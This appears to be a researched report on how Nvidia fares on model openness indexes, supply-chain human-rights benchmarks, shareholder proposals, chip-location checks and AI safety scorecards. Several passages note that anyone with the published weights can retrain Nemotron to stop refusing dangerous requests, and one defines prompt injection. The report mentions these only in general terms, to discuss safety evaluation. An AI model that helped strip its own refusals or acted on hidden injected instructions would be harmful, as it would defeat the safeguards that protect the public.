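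Assessors usually divide training data into pre-training data, which is mostly web text and computer code, and post-training data, which consists of the worked examples and practice tasks that a developer uses in the later stages of training.

### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its index on 1 December 2025. It awards up to three points on each of six components, averaging the scores for pre-training and post-training data, then converts the total from a score out of 18 to one out of 100. The table combines the scoring guide with the leaderboard to show where Nvidia gained points and where it still loses them. Olmo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

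| Component (3 points each) | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (2025) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (2026) | Olmo 3 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for weights | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Access to training data | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Licence for training data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Description of methods | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training code and its licence | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 18 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Score out of 100 | 67 | 83 | 89 |

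Nvidia gained three points by adopting a freer licence and publishing the whole training process, after previously naming only the software tools. It is one point behind Olmo because it does not share all its data. All three models lose two points because people who reuse the data must credit its source.

Nvidia had already reached 83 in March 2026 with Nemotron 3 Super. At the time, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it behind only models from the Allen Institute and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. By November, the fourteen models at 89 all came from research organisations, including the Swiss AI Initiative, so no commercial developer ranked above Nvidia. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest, at 6, or one point out of 18.

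A company that published weights under an unrestricted licence and nothing else would score 33. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come close to this, since Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI disclosed little beyond the weights and licence.

The scale is coarse in places. To earn two points for access to pre-training data, a developer must describe its full data mix and release more than 1 trillion tokens. Nvidia has released over 10 trillion and gets the same two points as a developer that barely passes 1 trillion. A developer that withholds a few small datasets gets the same two points as one that withholds most of its data. Readers who care mainly about data will learn more from the component scores and the data itself than from the total score.

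Artificial Analysis also partnered with Nvidia to measure Ultra's intelligence and speed before release, as it discloses in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). There is no sign that this affected the openness scores, which anyone can check against public documents. The intelligence results were not especially flattering to Nvidia either. Ultra scored 47.7, the best of any American open-weight model but below the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, which scored 53.9.

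### The European Open Source AI Index

A small team of academics and volunteers at Radboud University in the Netherlands runs the non-profit European Open Source AI Index. They judge each model on 14 criteria, including whether a peer-reviewed paper describes it and whether the Open Source Initiative has approved its licences.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama Nemotron* covers Llama Nemotron Super, an Nvidia model from July 2025. According to the assessment, Nvidia published the finished weights, a post-training dataset, and well-documented training code. The assessors found no disclosure of the data used to train Llama 3.3, the Meta model that Nvidia started from. People who want Llama 3.3's weights must accept Meta's licence, which the Open Source Initiative does not recognise as open. The Initiative had not approved Nvidia's licence for the finished model either.

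The assessors made at least one mistake. They wrote that the model card has no information on architecture or training, but they linked to the card for a model from another developer, Nexusflow.

Artificial Analysis assessed the same model but judged the disclosure of its data differently. It gave one point out of three for access to pre-training data because Meta had described its sources in general terms, whereas the Dutch team found nothing. It also gave only one point for post-training data, where the Dutch team noted that Nvidia had published a dataset.

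In the August 2026 edition, Llama Nemotron is 38th of 123 entries. The entries appear to be listed from most to least open, with ties in reverse alphabetical order. If so, Llama Nemotron is tied with nine other models, which together fill places 32 to 41.

| Model | Developer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 4 |
| SmolLM | Hugging Face | 5 |
| Instella | AMD | 11 |
| Llama Nemotron | Nvidia | 38 |
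| Phi | Microsoft | 47 |
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | 61 |
| Granite | IBM | 71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 74 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta | 112 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 118 |

Nvidia's additions account for the 74 places between Llama Nemotron and the Meta model it is built on. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in chips, ranks higher with a much smaller model. IBM ranks only 71st, although it had the top score in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, so doing well on a disclosure questionnaire is clearly different from releasing the materials.

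The European Open Source AI Index listed no Nemotron 3 model in August. Nvidia pre-trained these models itself on data it largely describes, so the missing information about Meta's data would no longer count against them. Nvidia's current licence might still count against them, because the Open Source Initiative has not approved it.

### What Nvidia released with Nemotron 3 Ultra

Ultra, released in June 2026, is a good test of how much Nvidia will share. The table draws on Nvidia's (2026) model card, its technical report and its reference page on the Nemotron family.

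| Component | Published | Partial or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The base model, the finished model, a 4-bit version and the reward model that scored answers during training | Possibly some of the teacher models |
| Pre-training data | Named datasets totalling about 12 trillion tokens | Users need approval for much of the code, math and multilingual data |
| Post-training data | Large parts of the fine-tuning data and the practice environments | Fourteen private datasets, and others bought from suppliers |
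| Code | A training recipe and most of the testing software | The full reinforcement-learning process and the set-up for six benchmarks |
| Documentation | A technical report, a model card and a list of 226 datasets | Total training compute and the size of dozens of datasets |
| Licence | OpenMDW-1.1, which permits commercial use | Datasets have their own terms |

Nvidia published five models with "Teacher" in their names on 14 August 2026 without announcing them. Its reference page does not make clear whether they are the models that taught Ultra.

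Nvidia says the 226 datasets contain 14.8 trillion tokens. The six groups of pre-training data that it lists in its public collection total 12.0 trillion, about four-fifths as many if Nvidia counted both the same way. It trained Ultra on about 20 trillion tokens, so it presumably used some text more than once. Anyone can access a small sample of the data, but users must ask for approval to get the remaining code, math and multilingual data. The licence then lets them train models on it.

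Five of the fourteen private datasets come from other companies or their models. They include translations from TAUS, programming exercises from HackerRank and search tasks made with Gemini 3 and GPT-5. Nvidia may not have the right to publish these. It made the other nine itself, and they range from Minesweeper and Sudoku puzzles to software repair tasks. Outsiders lose little by not seeing the Sudoku puzzles, but the software tasks matter more because Nvidia promotes Ultra for that kind of work.

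Nvidia's list of datasets is useful even where the data itself is missing. For example, it names SWE-Bench Verified among the seeds, or existing material used to produce new examples, for a post-training dataset that teaches the model to choose between software fixes. Nvidia also reports Ultra's score on SWE-Bench Verified, which could be too high if the test's own problems were in the training data. The dataset's entry is too brief to show whether they were. Even if the score is too high, it is still the lowest of the seven on the model card, at 70.7. Nvidia's technical report gives Ultra 71.9 and gives three of the same rivals scores between 2 and 6 points lower than the card does, so Ultra looks more competitive in the report.

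Nvidia also discloses some unflattering facts about its data. In samples of 3,000 documents from several datasets, it found that between 64% and 99% never mentioned age, gender or ethnicity. In two of the datasets, references to men outnumbered references to women, and "White" made up 43% to 44% of the mentions of ethnicity. Nvidia also noticed that some of the models it used to generate examples favoured particular political entities or nationalist narratives, and it removed the examples it could catch with keyword filters.

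Ultra's licence lets users do almost anything with the weights. In the model card, Nvidia advises against bypassing Ultra's safety guardrails without adding similar ones, but this advice would be hard to enforce against someone with a copy. A Dell version of the Hugging Face page could confuse a careful user about the terms, because its header lists the older NVIDIA Open Model License while the text below lists OpenMDW-1.1. The text is probably right, because Nvidia's reference page also lists OpenMDW-1.1. Nvidia released the smaller Nano and Super models under an earlier Nvidia licence and has not changed their terms.

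Artificial Analysis does not discuss Ultra's openness in its release article. Under the company's scoring guide, Ultra should earn 15 points, for a score of 83, the same as Super VL. If the assessors decided that the incomplete reinforcement-learning recipe was not an end-to-end guide, they could give as little as one point for code, which would lower the score to 72.

### What outsiders think of the data and recipes

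Reviewers generally praise how much Nvidia releases, as DeepLearning.AI did in *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Artificial Analysis called the Nemotron family "highly open" in 2025, citing its detailed technical reports, open-source tools and datasets.

The German technology site heise online gave the smaller Nano model a more mixed review in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*. Its reviewer found that the 10 trillion tokens of downloadable data made the models significantly more transparent, but pointed out that hardly anyone with affordable hardware could train on them. Most people will therefore inspect the data or use small parts of it. The reviewer also found that the data runs to June 2025, but the model gave June 2024 when asked for its knowledge cutoff. Publishing a dataset does not guarantee that the documentation is accurate, but it gives outsiders a chance to notice errors.

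Andreas Liesenfeld, a co-founder of the European index, accused Nvidia's partner Mistral of "open-washing" because it released the weights of Mistral Large 3 but withheld the training data (Liesenfeld, 2025). He argued that without documented data, nobody can properly evaluate a model or test whether it complies with the law. Nvidia's Ultra meets much more of his standard than Mistral Large 3 does. But Mistral belongs to the coalition building the basis for Nemotron 4, and a model with several developers may contain data that one of them refuses to publish. Nvidia could prevent that by agreeing on disclosure rules with its partners before training begins.

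### Why openness is different from safety disclosure

None of the 18 points in the Artificial Analysis index is for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. Artificial Analysis accepts that safety can be a reason to withhold information and says it presumes no ideal score.

A developer can lose points for a sensible precaution. If Olmo's developer removed dangerous virology papers from the pre-training data it publishes, its access score for that data would fall from three to two. Because the index averages the scores for the two kinds of data, the total would fall by half a point to 15.5, and the overall score from 89 to 86.

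These openness scores don't predict safety framework scores, or the reverse. Some closed models from OpenAI and xAI share the lowest openness score, 6, but Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 33% and xAI's 16%. Nvidia's framework also scored 16%.

Ultra's model card also reports no tests of dangerous abilities in its benchmark table, which compares Ultra with six other models on coding, mathematics, long documents and many other tasks. Nvidia discloses some of the data used in Ultra's safety training, but the main card does not report how well that training worked. The data include 44,091 examples in a general safety dataset, 132,067 multilingual ones, and sets on malicious code and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Nvidia does not give the size of the malicious-code set or name the model that generated it.

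Nvidia publishes more information on safety, privacy and bias in separate subcards. In the bias subcard, it lists nine characteristics, including age, disability and religion, across which it tested Ultra for comparable results. These tests fit the emphasis on discrimination in Nvidia's safety framework, but they do not show whether Ultra could help someone make a weapon.

Artificial Analysis has independently measured Ultra's reliability, which is only a small part of safety. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark tests factual recall and hallucination, the tendency to make up facts. Artificial Analysis gave Ultra 71% for avoiding hallucination and concluded that the model seldom answers factual questions when it lacks the answer. Nvidia reports 78.7% for avoiding hallucination on a test of the same name, the best of the seven models in its table, and 24.1% for accuracy, second from last. So Ultra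 recalls fewer facts than most of its rivals but appears less likely to make up answers, which is useful in a research assistant but has little bearing on misuse.

Openness has one large advantage for safety. Outside researchers can download Ultra, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and measure what it can then do. With a closed model, they usually need the developer's permission. Nvidia also publishes the base model, from before the training stages that include the safety datasets, so researchers can compare the two and see what the training changed. But malicious users can also use the base model, which spares them from removing that training. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how capable the model is and whether anyone runs the tests. Nvidia could make testing more likely by paying outside researchers to do it and publishing their results.

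### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, where it publishes Nemotron. Nvidia will pay $11.9 billion for the company and around $1 billion in shares to keep its staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users. Nvidia says it is the largest contributor, with over 500 models.

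Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia declined to comment. The questions are part of a wider antitrust investigation that began under President Biden. Such inquiries are routine in large mergers and don't show wrongdoing. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Specialists worried about losing access to that software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open.

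Huang made similar promises about Hugging Face when Nvidia confirmed the deal, saying that it would keep supporting models from every developer and chips from every maker, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Sceptics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) replied that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. The newspaper also expects rival chipmakers to become less willing to rely on the site. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* suggests that the department's concern comes from Hugging Face's role as a place to host and test new models.

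These objections are mostly about competition in chips and distribution, but testing raises a similar conflict of interest. Huang said Nvidia would help improve the site's "model evaluation", and Nvidia's own models are among those people evaluate there. An owner could gain an advantage without changing any score, by choosing which benchmarks the site features or how prominently a ranking appears. Nvidia could guard against this by leaving decisions about rankings to people outside the company and publishing the rules.

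Download counts would have the same problem. Nvidia cites about 19 million Hugging Face downloads of Nemotron models in the 30 days to August 2026 as evidence of their popularity, but after the purchase it would own Hugging Face, which counts the downloads.

The deal would affect the openness indexes less, because neither Artificial Analysis nor Radboud University belongs to Hugging Face. It would still complicate the European list, where Hugging Face's SmolLM ranks fifth, because Nvidia would then own a model family 33 places above its current one.

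## How has Nvidia been judged as a supplier of chips?

Nvidia scores badly as a hardware company. The World Benchmarking Alliance gave it 14.2 out of 100 for human rights in 2022, and KnowTheChain gave it 11 out of 100 in 2025 for its efforts against forced labour. Both scores mainly concern the people who make its products. Investors, campaigners and American legislators have also questioned Nvidia about who buys its chips and where they end up. They have criticised the company and made demands of it, but have not scored it on this.

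### The 2022 human-rights score

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2022 Company Scoresheet* (2022) rated Nvidia only on its supply chain, because Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. The criteria follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should find out where they may be harming people, act on what they find and provide a remedy.

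| Theme | Score | Out of | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and policies | 3.1 | 10 | 31% |
| Embedding respect and due diligence | 1.4 | 25 | 6% |
| Remedies and grievance channels | 3.5 | 20 | 18% |
| Company practices | 3.3 | 25 | 13% |
| Responses to serious allegations | 2.8 | 20 | 14% |

Nvidia's score for allegations, 2.8 out of 20, was probably calculated from its scores in the other four themes. It earned 11.3 of the 80 points in those themes, or 14.1%, and 14.1% of 20 is 2.8. The assessors seem to have found no serious allegation to judge and to have used Nvidia's average instead.

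Nvidia did best on written policy. It received full marks for endorsing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Guiding Principles, and some credit because a board committee oversees human rights. It did worst on due diligence, which means identifying and dealing with risks to people. Its 1.4 points in that theme came entirely from half points earned elsewhere in the theme, so it apparently received none of the 15 points for due diligence itself.

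The assessors marked many items "not met" for narrower reasons:

- Nvidia respects workers' right to form unions "as defined by local laws" and did not explain what it expects in countries that restrict unions.
- It requires suppliers to follow an industry code that generally caps the working week at 60 hours including overtime. The assessors wanted a regular week of no more than 48 hours.
- Its commitment on minerals covered tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold but not others in its products, such as cobalt and mica.
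- It gave social and environmental matters 5 of the 100 points in its quarterly reviews of suppliers, and the assessors couldn't tell how those points affected decisions to keep or drop a supplier. A supplier could lose all five and still score 95.
- It did not link the pay of directors or senior managers to human rights.

"Not met" means only that the analysts found no public information that satisfied the full criterion. Nvidia commented on several items, but the analysts judged the comments irrelevant to their questions.

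Nvidia's policies improved between 2020 and 2022, but its due diligence score did not. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2020 Company Scoresheet* (2020) gave it 4.5 out of 26. That total can't be compared with the 2022 total because the 2020 assessment used only 13 core indicators, but some individual items can be compared. Nvidia's mark for committing to respect human rights rose from 1 to 2 out of 2, and its mark for committing to remedy harm rose from 0 to 1, mostly because of a new human-rights policy in July 2022. It scored zero in both years on identifying, assessing, acting on and tracking risks.

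### Newer human-rights benchmarks

The 2022 score is out of date because it relies on documents from 2018 to mid-2022, before the boom in demand for AI chips, and because the World Benchmarking Alliance has since changed its method. The latest edition of its *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* covers around 100 companies and has dropped the separate themes for company practices and allegations. That change alone would hardly have helped Nvidia, which earned 8.0 of the 55 points (14.5%) in the three remaining themes in 2022.

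Neither Nvidia nor any other electronics company is among the ten highest scorers in the new edition. The Italian energy company Eni leads with 94.4. Carmakers, the lowest-scoring sector, meet 44% of the requirements on average, so electronics manufacturers must have averaged more, and a company that still scored about 14 would now be far behind.

Nvidia's weakest area in 2022 was due diligence, where American companies in general have fallen behind. Cole (2026) reports in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* that American companies average 34.1 out of 100 for due diligence, compared with 51.8 for companies from Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and France. She names Intel among the American companies that failed items on putting policies into practice.

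The World Benchmarking Alliance also runs a broader and shallower Social Benchmark of 2,000 companies. Nvidia scored 6.5 out of 20 in the 2023 assessment, made up of 4.0 out of 10 for respecting human rights, 1.0 out of 6 for decent work and, by subtraction, 1.5 out of 4 for ethical conduct. Nvidia does better in this assessment than in the 2022 benchmark, probably because a short list of questions gives more weight to having a policy. Few companies do well on supply chains. In January 2026, the World Benchmarking Alliance announced with its *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026) that fewer than 10% of the 2,000 companies assess human-rights risks in their supply chains and fewer than 5% pay a living wage.

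### Forced labour

KnowTheChain gives the clearest comparison between Nvidia and other chipmakers. Business and Human Rights Centre's *2025 KnowTheChain ICT benchmark* (2025) assessed how the 45 largest companies in information and communications technology deal with forced labour among their suppliers. The table gives some of the scores that Computing's *Tech industry is failing to root out forced labour in supply chains* (2025) reported.

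| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 61 |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 53 |
| Cisco | 51 |
| Average of all 45 | 20 |
| Qualcomm | 14 |
| Texas Instruments | 12 |
| Nvidia | 11 |
| Broadcom | 8 |
| Infineon | 8 |
| SMIC | 3 |

Nvidia scored about half the benchmark's average, which was typical of companies that mainly make or design chips. Samsung also makes chips but scored 61, so making chips doesn't prevent a much better result. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's press release for the benchmark, *Forced labour remains a huge risk in tech industry supply chains* (2025), lists Nvidia first among five companies it accuses of putting workers at risk. The other four all scored lower, so Nvidia is probably listed first because it is well known.

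The researchers invited the companies to take part in April 2024, sent them questionnaires and let them comment on the first findings that autumn. Nearly two-thirds supplied additional public information. The researchers also interviewed 29 migrant workers at 16 sites in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, so the subject is relevant to Nvidia's business. In one case study of forced labour, Bangladeshi workers at a Malaysian plastics factory had paid heavy fees to get their jobs, worked seven days a week, went up to six months without pay and faced threats of deportation if they complained. The factory supplied two of the 45 companies, but Computing does not name the two.

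Nvidia's KnowTheChain score fell from 31 in 2020 to 11 in 2025, but its conduct did not necessarily get worse. Cole writes that KnowTheChain now gives more weight to practice, such as investigating harm and involving workers in decisions, and less to promises. A company that published the same policies in both years could therefore lose many points. The whole sector scored poorly on practice. Companies averaged 5 out of 100 on purchasing practices, which include the prices and deadlines a buyer sets, and 84% scored zero. All 45 companies scored zero on their responses to allegations of forced labour.

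The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre warns that the evidence comes from companies' survey answers and public statements, and that neither suppliers nor workers have verified it.

### Policies and allegations without a score

The same organisation, now called the Business and Human Rights Centre, has recorded Nvidia's policies without grading them. For its *US corporate human rights index* (2025), which covers 54 American companies, its researchers checked in August 2025 what Nvidia said on a list of topics. They found a human-rights policy, a supplier code, a minerals policy and an independently run hotline that anyone can use anonymously. They found no evidence that Nvidia consults the people its business affects, has a living-wage policy for suppliers, or publicly supports laws that would make due diligence compulsory.

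They also noted that Nvidia does not publish a transparency report or belong to the Global Network Initiative, whose members make commitments on privacy and free expression. Technology companies typically use transparency reports to list government demands for user data or content removal. These reports matter more for a company that holds people's messages than for one that sells processors, though Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would bring it a large hosting business.

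The index is meant to show whether American companies weaken their commitments over time. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the index does not evaluate the quality of policies, so an entry for Nvidia is neither a pass nor a fail.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has also asked Nvidia to respond to allegations in several news stories. Some concern coltan from the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo and gold from Venezuelan mines, which go into the chips. Another concerns customers' use of American technology to help China build its system of mass surveillance. The Centre has passed on these accusations without ruling on them.

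### What Nvidia asks of its customers

Nvidia describes its customer checks in the July 2022 human-rights policy that the World Benchmarking Alliance quotes. It checks every customer against US government restriction lists and requires customers, resellers and distributors to follow US export law. When it knows too little about a potential customer, it pays an outside firm to investigate. An internal team considers whether new products could be used against the policy's aims. Nvidia promises that if it learns a business partner is using its products in connection with human-rights abuses, it will restrict or stop business with that partner until it has "high confidence" that the abuse has ended.

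The assessors gave Nvidia no credit for any of this because they judged that the checks concerned people who use the products, while their questions concerned harm involved in making them. Nor did they credit human-rights training for Nvidia's worldwide sales organisation, because they were looking for training of purchasing staff. Both decisions make sense for a benchmark of supply chains. But sales staff are the employees most likely to notice a suspicious buyer, so the score of 14.2 leaves out the part of Nvidia's policy most relevant to AI.

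An obvious weakness of the policy is that its checks against government lists catch only buyers the government has already named, and its promise to stop business applies only once Nvidia becomes aware of abuse. A chip may pass through a distributor, a server maker and a cloud company before anyone uses it, and each step makes Nvidia less likely to find out about abuse. Nvidia could reasonably answer that no component supplier can supervise every end user, but an outside review could at least show how often the checks lead Nvidia to refuse a sale.

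### Shareholder proposals

Investors have asked for an independent report on Nvidia's customer checks, with particular attention to surveillance and AI. PRI, an investor network that keeps a database of shareholder resolutions, records the proposal in *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION*. The proposal dates from no later than May 2024, and the filers withdrew it before shareholders could vote. Filers often withdraw proposals when a company offers talks or concessions, so a withdrawal is not necessarily a defeat.

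In a more recent proposal, the filers wanted Nvidia to explain why it sells to armed forces, according to PRI's *Rationale for Engaging in Military Sales at NVIDIA CORPORATION*. They argued that Nvidia also owns stakes in AI companies with military contracts, that some investors consider government work low in value, and that shareholders needed to know how that work pays off in the long run. They quoted a warning in Nvidia's annual report that controversy over the effects of its products could damage its reputation or expose it to legal liability.

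This is probably the 2026 resolution on AI, conflict zones and military contracts that the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious and other investors, lists as filed (ICCR, 2026). The resolution does not appear among the stockholder proposals in Boardroom Alpha's *NVDA 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). A proposal can miss the ballot if its filers withdraw it or regulators let the company exclude it.

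| Proposal | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent report on customer checks | By May 2024 | Withdrawn |
| Reasons for military sales | 2026 season, probably | Not on the 2026 ballot |
| Emissions from customers' use of products | June 2026 | 18% in favour |
| Reports on religious staff groups and on diversity policy | June 2026 | Defeated |
| Simple majority voting | June 2026 | Approved, but not binding |
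| Easier rules for calling special meetings | Before 2026 | 6.8% in favour |

In June 2026 shareholders voted on a proposal from the investment firm Green Century, which asked Nvidia to report the emissions its products cause after sale, when customers run them. Green Century's *Shareholders Call for NVIDIA to Report Carbon Costs of AI* (2026) says that Nvidia's competitors already disclose this. The proposal won 18% of the votes cast. The earlier proposal on special meetings won 6.8%, according to PRI's *Special shareholder meeting at NVIDIA CORPORATION*.

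The arguments over emissions closely resemble those over misuse. Corporate Knights' *There's a paradox at the heart of Nvidia's sustainability performance* quotes an analyst who thinks Nvidia cannot be responsible for where the AI industry gets its electricity, even though its chips make up much of the infrastructure. But the filers point out on ICCR's website that Nvidia has set a 2030 target for the emissions intensity of the products it sells. Nvidia has therefore accepted some responsibility for what its chips do after they are sold, at least for energy, and the filers want figures that would let them check its progress.

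Shareholders do not appear to have voted in 2025 or 2026 on any resolution asking Nvidia about chip smuggling or about verifying where its chips are. Pressure on these issues has come mainly from Congress.

### Chip location and shut-off features

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have evaded the rules by buying through companies elsewhere. In April 2025 the House select committee on competition with China asked Nvidia for details of its sales in China and Southeast Asia, after investigating how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had obtained its chips. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's instructions on what it may sell and where. The next month Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. That claim became hard to defend in December 2025, when the Justice Department announced that it had broken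 up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are a bad investment because it services and supports only authorised products.

Some legislators want export-controlled chips to have a built-in way to verify their location. As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require this and would oblige exporters to report diverted chips.

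One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Mainland China is farther than that, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply proves much less, because the cause could be either distance or ordinary network delay.

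In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued mainly that a hidden control is a weakness that anyone who finds it can exploit, so building one in would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in route for government access, in which researchers found flaws. He also rejected the comparison with tools for locating or wiping a phone remotely, because those are optional software features that the phone's owner controls.

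Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Reber's argument is strong against remote shut-off but much weaker against location checks. Anyone who stole the means to send a shut-off command could disable data centers that run hospitals or banks, and Nvidia's large market share would make the damage worse. But a chip that answers a timing test of its location need not accept any commands, so an attacker who broke the system could fake a location but not switch the chip off. Customers might still object to a mandatory check, since they would have to trust whoever runs the servers and stores the answers.

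In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-center operators monitor their processors, including their location. It helps honest operators keep track of their equipment, but smugglers can choose not to install it. The announcement suggests that the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether checks should be compulsory and who should see the results, rather than about engineering.

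### AI safety ratings for chip suppliers

None of the well-known AI scorecards or human-rights benchmarks rates chip suppliers on AI safety, although a smaller one may exist. The closest is probably the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark*, which covers 200 technology companies, including hardware makers, and includes some questions about AI. Nvidia ranked 22nd of 100 companies in the 2020 edition, with 1.06 points out of 2. It is not in the top ten of the 2026 edition, where HP is fourth and Samsung shares sixth place.

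The assessment's AI criteria have become stricter. By the 2023 edition, 44 of the 200 companies had published ethical principles for AI after a coalition of investors pressed them to, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion*. In 2026 the assessors also looked at who oversees AI risks, how companies apply their principles and whether they consult outsiders, and found that only 24 of the 200 companies met their expectations. Nvidia has published principles on privacy, safety and security, transparency and nondiscrimination, but these alone would not satisfy the 2026 criteria.

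One indicator in the 2026 edition covers human-rights impact assessments of AI systems. According to WikiRate, a company must name the system or region it assessed, identify the people at risk, consult stakeholders and keep monitoring the effects. The indicator applies to AI that a company develops or obtains from others, so Nvidia could meet it by thoroughly assessing its own Nemotron models, without examining any customers that train models on its chips.

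## Do the existing scorecards fit a chipmaker that also releases open models?

The existing scorecards fit Nvidia's models fairly well but cover almost nothing about its chips. In a sample of ten indicators from the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, four apply to Nvidia as they stand, four need rewording because anyone can download its models, and two hardly apply. The items that fit badly are a weak reason to leave Nvidia out, because removing them from the transparency index barely changes the scores of the open-weight developers already in that index.

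### Ten indicators applied to Nvidia

| Indicator | Index | Fit | What Nvidia has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | As it stands | No results in the main model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Outside testing before release | Safety | As it stands | No provision for it in the safety framework |
| Computing power used in the final training run | Transparency | As it stands | No total for Ultra |
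| Overlap between training data and test questions | Transparency | As it stands | Many of the data sources, but no measure of overlap |
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Safety | Needs rewording | The full weights, which anyone can retrain |
| Safety incidents and the company's response | Safety | Needs rewording | A list of possible responses, including withdrawal |
| Amount of usage | Transparency | Needs rewording | Requests on its own servers, and download counts |
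| Measures against theft of weights | Transparency | Needs rewording | A promise to restrict access to models with frontier abilities |
| Strategy for existential safety | Safety | Hardly applies | A statement that it has no frontier model in development |
| Statistics on enforcing the usage policy | Transparency | Hardly applies | A licence that restricts almost no uses of Ultra |

The four indicators that apply unchanged concern what a developer does before release, when an open-weight model is no different from any other. The first indicator's definition mentions frontier models, but the Future of Life Institute applies it to each company's flagship, including Mistral's. The indicator covers tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement and deception. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai all failed the risk assessment domain, where reviewers found little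 or nothing to assess. Unless Nvidia has published such tests elsewhere, it would probably fail too.

Nvidia could do unusually well on the overlap indicator. None of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 disclosed how much of their training data matched the tests they reported. Nvidia has published much of its training data, so it could search that data for test questions and publish the result, and outsiders could repeat the search. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in the final training run, so Nvidia could also stand out by publishing that one number.

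The fine-tuning indicator needs the most rewording. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes between retraining on a company's own platform, where the company's filters stay active, and a full release of weights, after which users can disable every protection. It records that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released flagship weights with no tamper-resistant safeguards. Nvidia would presumably receive the same entry, which is accurate but doesn't separate careful open-weight developers from careless ones. It would be more useful to ask whether the developer had retrained its own model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measured what the model could do.

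The Institute also treats openness inconsistently. Its privacy indicator, in the same domain, gives companies credit if customers can run the model on their own computers, which requires the weights. If a company publishes nothing about its policy on weights, the Institute assumes that the public cannot get them.

The theft indicator would fit if it covered only weights that a company hasn't published. Eight of the thirteen companies in the transparency index describe their security measures. They include Anthropic and Google, which decline to answer many other questions, citing competition or security.

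Wan and colleagues have already reworded several usage questions to cover only the channels for which a developer has usage data. They also award a point if the developer says that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it, a rule meant for cases such as a cloud company that knows how much electricity a training run used. Nvidia could report the traffic on its own servers and explain that it cannot see how private copies are used. For downloads, it could name Hugging Face as the holder of the data until it owns Hugging Face.

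Incidents are harder to score. If someone retrains Nemotron, renames it and causes harm with it, assessors would have to decide whether the incident belongs on Nvidia's record. Nvidia could not withdraw the copy in any case, but it could remove the files from its own pages, warn the companies it knows to be using the model, and publish a corrected version. An indicator for open-weight developers should cover how quickly a company does these things and whether it has a list of people to warn.

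The indicator on existential safety applies to companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Assessors could reasonably leave it out for Nvidia, but they should keep the domain's other three indicators, which cover monitoring of models used inside the company, published safety research and support for outside researchers. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so a company with a C (2.0 points) in the other five domains would fall to about 1.7 if it failed this one.

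Enforcement statistics make sense for the version of Ultra that Nvidia hosts, where it can block users, but have little use for downloaded copies, because their licence has almost no rules to enforce.

### How much the poor fit affects scores

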